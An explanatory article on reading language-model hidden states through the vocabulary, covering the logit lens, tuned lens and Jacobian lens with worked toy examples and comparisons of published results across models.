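# Reading Meaning and Facts from a Language Model's Intermediate Layers Through Its Own Vocabulary

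## What does it mean to read a hidden state through the model's vocabulary?

Vocabulary projection is a family of methods for inspecting the inner workings of a language model. The model turns text into long vectors of numbers, revises them through a stack of layers, and finally converts the last vector into a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Vocabulary projection applies this final conversion to vectors from the middle of the stack, producing a ranked list of words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use these lists to find out what information the vectors carry at a given layer. The oldest and simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which dates from 2020.

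### From tokens to scores

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; BLOOM, an open multilingual model, has more than 250,000. Common English words usually have their own token. Rarer words are split into pieces, and each model splits them differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for looking inside language models.

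The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and tens of thousands in some large models. Older models then add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. Most current models encode position later, inside the attention step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

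The vector then passes through the layers. Its value at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward network"). The attention part consists of several attention heads, components that copy and transform information from one position to another. In models of the GPT type a position can take information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on:

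x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Applying these two lines at every layer makes the final hidden state the sum of the token's embedding, every attention update and every MLP update. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, but it does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. Each attention update is also a sum, of the outputs of that layer's heads, which work independently.

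Three operations turn the final hidden state into a prediction. First, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale. Next, the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, gives each token a score called a logit. The logit is the dot product of the token's row with the normalised state, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position in the text, although a chat interface uses only the prediction at the last position.

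The unembedding matrix scores which token comes next. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating it as the embedding matrix in reverse, using the example of a model with no layers. This model passes the embedding straight to the unembedding, so it can use only the current token, and the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows another. Given "Barack", it should score "Obama" highly. A vector that holds only the identity of the current token therefore need not decode to that token.

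### The logit lens

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the matrix that multiplies the last one can multiply any of them. The logit lens does exactly that:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state at any chosen layer and position, norm is the model's own final normalisation, and p is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. This calculation has no new parameters to fit. For example, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the final normalisation and W_U from the downloadable weights of Llama and Qwen models, records the residual stream during a single run, and applies the two operations layer by layer.

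A short derivation from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, makes clear what the formula computes. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits that the model will eventually produce are

W_U norm(h + all updates still to come).

The logit lens sets the updates from later layers to zero. Its output is therefore the prediction the model would make if, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, nothing more were added to the residual stream. In the real model, later layers do add updates that depend on h, so a top-ranked token in layer 10 may not appear in the final answer.

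The multiplication is possible because the lengths match, but the result may not make sense. A network could compute the same outputs as GPT-2 even if each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way. The vector would still contain all the information, but multiplying it by W_U would produce gibberish. We therefore need experiments to find out whether intermediate states decode to sensible words.

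The blogger nostalgebraist ran that experiment in 2020, in the post that introduced the logit lens. The post mainly examined the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, and mostly used the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as test text. A grid of plots showed the top-ranked token at each position for every second layer. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register. By the middle of the network, the model's final top prediction was often already near the top of the ranking, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

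Individual cells of the grid were often wrong in understandable ways. After "an aut", the beginning of "an autoregressive language model", intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", before later layers switched to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the leading token was "million" in some intermediate layers, but GPT-2's final prediction was a comma, where the abstract has "billion". The lens is expected to reproduce GPT-2's mistakes, because its formula contains the model's weights and no information about the right answer.

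The post also reported that the input tokens seemed to disappear. After a single layer, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output more than the token the model had just read. Two readers objected to nostalgebraist's use of Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure this, because it is not symmetric, so "far from the output" and "far from the input" need separate checks. A second set of plots, measured relative to the input, weakened the finding. Input tokens did drop in rank at once, but often only to the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and a few stayed much higher. One of these was "plasma", in a text built so that the model would have to repeat the word later. Where the repetition was due, "plasma" reached the top rank only in the last few layers.

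The post gives two reasons to expect the middle of the network to share a coordinate system with the end. First, a layer that only adds to its input leaves the vector unchanged unless it has learned to do otherwise. Second, the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make a shared coordinate system likely but don't guarantee it. Belrose and colleagues later found that the plain logit lens does badly on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, especially in early layers, and that these models need a corrected lens.

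### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of three numbers, and it leaves out normalisation. The hidden state is (1.0, 0.2, 0.8) and the row for "tower" is (0.5, 0, 2), so the logit of "tower" is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1. The other rows work the same way. The next layer then adds the update (0.6, 0, −0.1), which changes the state to (1.6, 0.2, 0.7).

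| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability | Change from update | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.40 | +1.2 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Rome | (0, 2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| tower | (0.5, 0, 2) | 2.1 | 0.44 | +0.1 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| the | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Before the update "tower" leads narrowly. Afterwards "Paris" leads by a wide margin. The column in the middle of the table needs no knowledge of the hidden state: it comes from multiplying W_U by the update alone. This works because matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

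W_U (h + u) = W_U h + W_U u,

and it means that a researcher can decode one layer's contribution separately, as a ranked list in its own right. Here the list reads "Paris", "tower", "Rome", "the". The state as a whole shows which tokens are ahead, and the update shows which tokens this layer pushed. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats this second reading as an extension of the logit lens to single components, under the name direct logit attribution. The word "direct" matters. An update may leave every logit unchanged and still be important, because a later layer reads it and acts on it.

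The additivity holds for logits but not for probabilities, which *IG-Lens* (2026) points out about the whole class of methods. The update raises the logit of "tower" by 0.1, yet the probability of "tower" falls from 0.44 to 0.25. A formula from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, explains why. An update multiplies each token's weight in the softmax by the exponential of the logit it adds, and the softmax then divides by the new total. The weight of "Paris" grows by a factor of 3.3 and that of "tower" by 1.1, while the total nearly doubles. Any token whose weight grows by a smaller factor than the total loses probability. The effect of an update also depends on the hidden state it is added to. If the first number of the hidden state had been 3.0 instead of 1.0, "Paris" would have started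 at a probability of 0.94, and the same logit increase of 1.2 would have raised it only to 0.98.

Normalisation mainly divides the vector by a measure of its size. Dividing by a single positive number doesn't change the order of the tokens in this example, only how sharply their probabilities differ. Doubling the first hidden state, for instance, raises the probability of "tower" from 0.44 to 0.53, still just ahead of "Paris". But the divisor depends on the whole state, so the contributions of single layers add up exactly only if they all use the final state's divisor. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead normalises each update by itself before projecting it, which gives a usable ranking but contributions that no longer add up exactly.

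Geva and colleagues tested how finely to divide the updates in MLP layers. An MLP update is a weighted sum of several thousand fixed vectors stored in the layer's weights, and the input determines only how much each vector contributes. The researchers randomly sampled these vectors from every layer of GPT-2 and of a model trained on Wikipedia text, and projected each one through the vocabulary. They then gave each vector's top 30 tokens to graduate students in natural language processing, who marked any pattern that covered at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

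For the stored vectors in GPT-2, about 37 per cent of the top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, against 16 per cent for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For whole MLP updates the figure was 12 per cent, excluding the annotators' category of punctuation and function words. The corresponding figures for the Wikipedia model were 55 per cent for stored vectors, 23 per cent for random vectors and 20 per cent for whole updates. So a vector can be projected onto the vocabulary without being readable. A whole MLP update combines so many stored vectors that its top tokens often have no common theme, even though those of the individual vectors may.

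The outputs of individual attention heads can also be projected onto the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite a well-known study that did this with GPT-2, using sentences where the next word should be one of two names mentioned earlier. The projections revealed some heads that promote the correct name, such as "Mary", and others that suppress it. The hidden state as a whole shows only their net effect.

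### The last position and the positions before it

The formula takes a hidden state from any position in the text, and the position changes what the words mean. At the last position of a prompt, the model turns the hidden state into its prediction of the next token, so the listed words are naturally read as candidates for that token. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The layers shown start at layer 15, and in the lower ones the lens returns words such as "been", "not" and "a", any of which could follow "has". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear, and at layer 29, "eight" appears.

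"Eight" is a good continuation, but "spider" is a poor one, since hardly any sentence runs "the animal that spins webs has spider". "Spider" is a step on the way to the answer. So even at the last position, the list can include both candidates for the next token and words related to the topic in some other way.

This second kind of content matters more at earlier positions. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the text already settles that "is" follows "Tower". The model still computes a prediction at "Tower", but later positions can also draw on the state there through attention. When the model reaches "the city of", it needs information about the tower, and the end of the tower's name is an obvious place for earlier layers to have put it. Elhage and colleagues think that, more generally, the residual stream often sets aside part of its capacity for tokens other than the one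 at its own position.

In Lincroft and colleagues' demonstration of their tool, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Both words name the Eiffel Tower's location, and neither is the most likely next word after its name. But "Paris" does follow "Eiffel Tower" in captions and addresses, so a reading from one layer and position cannot show whether the state describes the entity or predicts the continuation. Distinguishing the two requires counts over many names and kinds of attribute.

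Models that accept images offer a clearer case. They cut a picture into patches and feed one vector per patch through the same layers as the text. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens at the patch positions and treats the resulting words as names for what each patch shows. Predicting a next word makes little sense for an image patch, so the words are useful only as a description.

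In each of these cases, someone has to interpret a list of tokens to decide what the vector encodes. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a list headed by "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", from which a human evaluator concludes that the vector encodes breakfast, even though the word "breakfast" may not be in the list. Some researchers now use another language model for this step. Either way, the interpretation is a judgement, and a reader who knows the expected answer will more easily see a theme.

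### How the method differs from a linear probe

The linear probe was the standard tool for finding information in hidden states before the logit lens, and it is still widely used. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a text is in Spanish, and collects labeled examples. The researcher then records the model's hidden states on those examples and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier does well on new examples, the states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

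The logit lens is mathematically similar to a linear probe. Each row of W_U is a set of weights for a weighted sum, as in a probe, so one could call the lens a probe with as many classes as the vocabulary has tokens. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) discusses it under the heading of linear probes. A probe's weights are learned from the researcher's labelled examples, whereas the lens reuses weights that the model learned for its own predictions. As Zhang and colleagues note, a researcher can therefore apply the lens to any state without a dataset or training.

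A trained probe can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) gives an addition example. Suppose a probe has to produce the first digit of a sum from a hidden state that contains only the digits of the question. The probe can memorise that 1 and 7 make 8, and likewise for every other pair. It would then be right about half the time even if the model had computed nothing, because it lacks only the carry from the next column. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't memorise these sums. If it ranks "8" highest, the hidden state already points in the direction that the model uses to produce an "8".

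Reading a hidden state through the vocabulary reveals only what tokens can name, whereas a probe can test for any property that a researcher can label. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, mentions that models keep track of the length in characters of a line of text. A probe can be trained to predict that length, but the vocabulary may have no natural word for it. When a concept has several names, its score is spread across all of them. To measure how far a model leaned towards "yes", *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* had to add up the probabilities of the word with and without a leading space and with and without a capital, and for the Chinese-developed Qwen, the Chinese equivalents too. A name that the vocabulary splits into several tokens has no row of its own in W_U. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,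 the logit lens can rank "Paris" first, but only one of the four pieces of "Colosseum".

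## When can the output vocabulary read intermediate layers, and what corrections help?

The logit lens needs no training because it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. If adding a vector to the last hidden state raises the logit of "Paris", the same vector in layer 10 should also stand for Paris. The residual stream makes this partly true because a "Paris" vector written early still points towards "Paris" at the end, unless a later layer cancels it.

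Where the model normalises also matters. Most current models normalise a copy of the state just before each attention or MLP layer reads it, and leave the residual stream itself unchanged. Some older designs normalise the stream after every update. An intermediate state in such a network has not yet gone through the later normalisations, and applying only the final one does not prepare it for the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network of this older kind, therefore had to extend the lens.

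Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that even in a current model, only the last layers have to align with W_U, while earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Researchers call the resulting mismatch representational drift, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it as the main limit on the logit lens.

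The toy example from the previous section ended with the state (1.6, 0.2, 0.7), which gives "Paris" the highest logit, 3.2. Suppose an earlier layer stores the same content with the first two numbers swapped, as (0.2, 1.6, 0.7). The row for "Rome" is (0, 2, 0), so "Rome" gets a logit of 3.2, while "tower" gets 1.5 and "Paris" 0.4. After the softmax, "Rome" has a probability of 0.77 and "Paris" 0.05. The lens gives the wrong city a high probability even though the state still contains everything the model needs to answer "Paris".

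Multiplying the state by a matrix that swaps the two numbers back restores the right reading (semicolons separate the rows):

S = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1]

S (0.2, 1.6, 0.7) = (1.6, 0.2, 0.7)

The model's own later layers must make the same correction. Layers can only add to the state, so in this example they add (1.4, −1.4, 0). A state that carries Rome in the swapped format, (1.6, 0.2, 0.7), needs the opposite update, (−1.4, 1.4, 0). If the two cities are equally common, the average update is zero, and adding a constant to every state would not correct the swap. The correction has to depend on the state, so the methods below all multiply the state by a matrix, though they differ in how they find that matrix.

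### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues find the matrix by training. Their tuned lens puts an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector, in front of the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own A and b. The matrix A corrects changes of direction like the swap above. The constant b supplies what the later layers add on average. A network may come to rely on this average as a fixed offset, and a state without it can be unlike anything the output matrix normally receives.

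Training needs only ordinary text and the unmodified model. At each position the model's final distribution p serves as the target, and the training adjusts A and b so that the lens's distribution q comes as close to it as possible. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each map starts as the identity, so training begins from the plain logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. W_U stays fixed, which keeps the lens small. For the smallest GPT-2, A has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, whereas a new unembedding matrix would need almost 39 million for each layer. Because the target is the model's own output, training also doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't know, which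 is a risk with a linear probe trained on correct answers.

The 2023 paper documents several ways in which the uncorrected lens fails. In 2021, nostalgebraist had got little useful information from the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only partly. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, with part of a machine-learning abstract as the prompt, this extended logit lens still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of the smallest of Meta's OPT models, the logit lens's top token is often the token that the model has just read.

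Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. Averaged over a large amount of text, an unbiased reading of an early layer should give each token the same probability as the final layer does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average final outputs of two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, changes in a word's ranking across layers are hard to trust. A word may rise because the layers have added evidence for it, or because the lens gives it too little probability in all early layers. The tuned lens was much less biased, and it predicted the actual next token better than the logit lens on every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters.

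To look at drift directly, the researchers compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the numbers in the state vary together. In Pythia 12B, two numbers with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance, so drift is gradual. A map trained for one layer usually worked on its neighbours with a small loss, which was larger where the covariances differed more (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Maps trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made from it by further training, so a lens fitted once can serve for related models.

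In all these results, success means agreement with the final output. This measure is useful for finding the layer at which a model reaches its answer, but much less so for finding intermediate steps, because training a map to match the final answer rewards it for skipping them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which searches for partial results of arithmetic hidden in a model's states, uses the plain logit lens instead for this reason.

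### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction that does not train on the output at all, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute the matrix from the slopes of the model's own later layers. A Jacobian is a table of such slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th output number per unit of a very small change in the j-th input number. Here the input is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final hidden state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one:

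J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

E is the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the model's training data. The method depends on this average because the slopes in a single prompt mix a general tendency to say a word with how that prompt in particular uses the word. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. A word high on the list is then one that the state would make the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts.

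In the toy example, the later layers turn any state (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₂, x₁, x₃). The first output number has slope 0 with respect to x₁ and slope 1 with respect to x₂, and the other entries follow in the same way. The Jacobian is therefore the swap matrix S, and the lens reads "Paris". For a single position, the Jacobian can also be written as the identity matrix I, from the residual connection, plus the slopes of the later updates. If those updates did not depend on the state, their slopes would be zero and J would equal I. Multiplying by I changes nothing, so the logit lens is the special case J = I. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, checked this in code and found no difference between the two lenses' outputs when J = I. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens adds no constant vector.

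Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each number in the hidden state. Each reading then takes one matrix multiplication. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts, but Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten were enough to beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes fitting the lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs.

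### Which lens finds the unspoken step?

To compare the lenses, the Anthropic team built six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept, a single token that doesn't appear in the prompt and isn't the model's next word. A later post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, describes similar sets, with examples that illustrate five of the six. The sixth, order of operations, uses multi-step arithmetic.

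| Set | Example prompt | Unspoken concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | the opposite of "big", asked in Spanish | small |
| Association | strangers whisper and raise their phones when a woman shops | fame |
| Typo | a sentence that ends in "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

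For each prompt, the team chose one position in advance and applied each lens there at every layer. An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. To get one number per lens, the team plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the intermediate first.

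The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token can show little besides that token.

Single prompts show the same pattern. On a question with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens returns "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears in its list at some layers, but predictions of the output rank above it. When the prompt is the raw sequence of a fluorescent protein, the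 tuned lens gives the next letter, the logit lens gives mostly noise, and the Jacobian lens gives a coherent series of concepts.

These layer numbers appear to be percentages of the model's depth, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts the useful band of the Jacobian lens in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent. The Anthropic paper also compares the lenses directly with each other. For every vocabulary token, each lens has a vector that a hidden state must align with to score highly for that token. The cosine between two lenses' vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Agreement between the lenses changes with depth:

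| Layers | How similar the lenses are | What the readouts show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned vectors have a cosine of about 0.9; Jacobian vectors are nearly at right angles to both | No two lenses agree on the top token, and none gives a meaningful list |
| about 38–58 | The cosine between Jacobian and logit vectors climbs from near 0 to about 0.7 | The Jacobian lens finds intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses |
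| about 62–92 | Logit and Jacobian readouts converge; the tuned lens stays apart | Logit and Jacobian lenses both show intermediates; the tuned lens shows the coming output |
| last few | All three nearly coincide | The next token |

In the earliest band, the vectors of the logit and tuned lenses have a cosine similarity close to 1, yet the tuned lens predicts the final output better. The improvement comes from the constant b, which the cosine leaves out. When the researchers removed b, the KL divergence between the two readouts dropped almost to zero, so training had left the matrix A close to the identity in these layers. Because b is the same for every input, it can encode which words are common in general but not anything specific to the text being processed.

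*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on other models. With the tuned lens, the top tokens in early layers are mostly very frequent words. The study tested whether a learned bias caused this pattern and concluded that it did not, and that the early readouts reflect what the layers contain. However, a constant bias would also produce frequent words, because they are the best guess when nothing is known about the text. Both findings may be right, since the models differ. But until someone has tested a given model by removing the bias b, which is simple to do, its early tuned-lens readings are weak evidence about its input.

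The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, which the tuned lens is trained for. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The GPT-2 post also found that, on the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On the next size up, it ranked that token higher at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. These results agree with Anthropic's own data on next-token prediction. In the post, the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens two to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because it should be good at predicting them. The post tested only two small models, in a family on which the logit lens is unusually reliable, and did not test unspoken intermediates.

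### Where the advantage comes from

Anthropic presents the Jacobian lens as a way to correct for drift between layers. The invited review attributes more of the lens's benefit to averaging over later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after, so a lens that includes effects on later tokens should find it more easily. The review notes that Anthropic's own variant restricted to the current position only slightly outperforms the logit lens. It adds that the scores may not reflect a real gain in earlier layers, because an intermediate counts as recovered even if it appears only in a late layer, where the logit lens already works well.

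Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, split the average in the same way on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They counted the layer-and-position cells in which an intermediate was among the top ten tokens. Averaged over the six tasks, the full lens scored 18.7, more than a lens built only from effects on the same position (17.1) or only from effects on later positions (15.0). The later-position lens did as well as the full lens on multihop questions (16.8 against 16.6) but scored less than half as much on arithmetic (6.2 against 12.8). Including later positions seems to help the lens read facts that the model may mention later, but not partial sums that it needs immediately.

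The tuned and Jacobian lenses both replace many nonlinear layers with one matrix, so it is worth asking why their readouts differ so much. Yan and colleagues show that under one condition an averaged Jacobian is itself the result of a regression. Let f(h) be the average final state, from the current position onwards, that follows from the hidden state h. The linear map that fits f with the smallest squared error has the slope

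W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov denotes covariance. Integration by parts turns the average of the slopes into a different average, which involves the probability density p(h) of hidden states:

E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], with s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

If the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this into the second formula gives the first, so the averaged Jacobian equals the best linear readout exactly. The two differ when the states are not Gaussian. Even the best linear readout has some error, because a matrix cannot reproduce the nonlinear computation in the remaining layers. Yan and colleagues measured both the gap between the two readouts and this remaining error on Qwen3-8B, and found that both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. One possible explanation for the noise in early readings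 is that too much nonlinear computation remains after those layers.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the Gaussian condition does not hold in practice, because hidden states contain a few numbers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This makes the equation a weaker description of real models, but the gap between its two sides may be part of what makes the Jacobian lens useful. Suppose one number in the state is 1 if the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds "eight" whenever that number is above 0.5. Because "eight" always accompanies "spider", a regression gives the link a slope of 1. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change at 0 or at 1, which does not cross the threshold, so it gives a slope of 0. We would therefore read "eight" from a spider state with the regression, but only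 "spider" with the Jacobian. If the values were Gaussian, some states would lie right at the threshold and the two slopes would match.

The invited review gives a similar explanation for the tuned lens's failure, without the equation. A regression captures everything that usually follows from a concept, including steps the model has not yet taken, whereas a very small nudge leaves later nonlinear steps mostly unchanged. The lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens is fitted to the next-token distribution at one position and the Jacobian lens averages effects on many positions. The published comparisons do not show how much each difference contributes to the failure.

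### What survives the averaging

In place of the Gaussian assumption, Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions remain large after the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) measures how much, on average, a small push along v changes the final states. The other two factors, lag coherence ρ_τ and context coherence ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is high if the push has a similar effect on each of the following tokens, as the topic of a document might. Context coherence is high if the push has the same effect in different texts.

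The toy example shows the effect of low context coherence. Suppose the later layers swap the first two numbers in half of all prompts but not in the other half. The averaged Jacobian is then halfway between S and I, and it turns (0.2, 1.6, 0.7) into (0.9, 0.9, 0.7). "Paris" and "Rome" tie at 1.8, and "tower", which draws mostly on the third number, leads with 1.85. Averaging preserves the information that the later layers treat the same way in every prompt, but it erases the distinction between the two cities, even though the later layers handle that distinction correctly in each prompt.

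Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences whose hidden variables differed in how long they lasted, how fast they changed and how consistently the context treated them. The lens's strongest directions matched the hidden variables largely in the order the theory predicted. The study did not test this ordering on real language models, which are far more complicated. The theory still gives a reason to expect blind spots in the standard lens, which should suppress word class relative to topic because word class changes with almost every token. The researchers propose a family of lenses that weight the later positions differently to pick up such fast-changing information.

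Cancellation also appears in a full-sized model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens on the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. Across a distance of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's final output 2 per cent of the time, and the transported state had a cosine of 0.19 with the real one. Yet for a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the same matrix still put "Italy" at the top of the list. Most of the vector had cancelled out, but a few directions that were consistent across prompts remained. Overall agreement with the output is therefore a poor test of whether a lens can find a concept.

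### Results on open models

Researchers have now tested the Jacobian lens on many models outside Anthropic, with mixed results. In the example of the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* used the lens on Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" from layer 21, ranked first from layer 22 to 24. This was several layers earlier than with the logit lens. The invited review reports a successful replication of several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts.

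*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) ran the six recovery tasks on other architectures. On Pythia-2.8B, the Jacobian lens beat both older lenses on every task. Its middle-layer scores went as high as 0.66, but on two tasks it recovered almost nothing (0.04 and 0.008). On Nemotron, which combines attention with recurrent layers, it beat the logit lens on only one of the six tasks. On Mamba-2, which has a recurrent memory instead of attention, a Jacobian lens applied to that memory scored 0.56 on multihop questions. On the residual stream, the tuned lens scored 0.44 and the logit lens 0.38, the reverse of their order on Sonnet 4.5.

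Trained lenses can also help in choosing the layer at which to intervene. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) injected information into different layers of LLaMA-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to find the layer where this changed the answer most. The profiles of its trained lenses peaked at or next to that layer. The logit lens's profile rose all the way to the last layer, so it didn't help with this choice.

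Early layers remain difficult for all of these lenses. The noise there could mean that the layers hold nothing a word can name, or that the lens is at fault. The R-lens post, published on the Alignment Forum, gives good evidence that the lens is at fault. It simplifies the backward pass, based on the suspicion that errors build up as the slopes pass backwards through dozens of layers. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and replaces the curved functions inside MLP layers with straight lines. These changes don't affect the model's own computation or the form of the lens.

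With this change, the token "sushi" in a question about the capital of its country of origin gave "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. "Jordan" gave "basketball" at layer 4 instead of 20. For "Verona", "Italy" ranked first at about layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. The smallest models showed no gain, and the largest one tested, with 284 billion parameters, showed the most. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers reduced the number of correct answers more than removing those of the other lenses. This suggests that the models use these directions and that the early readings are more than associations with the word just read.

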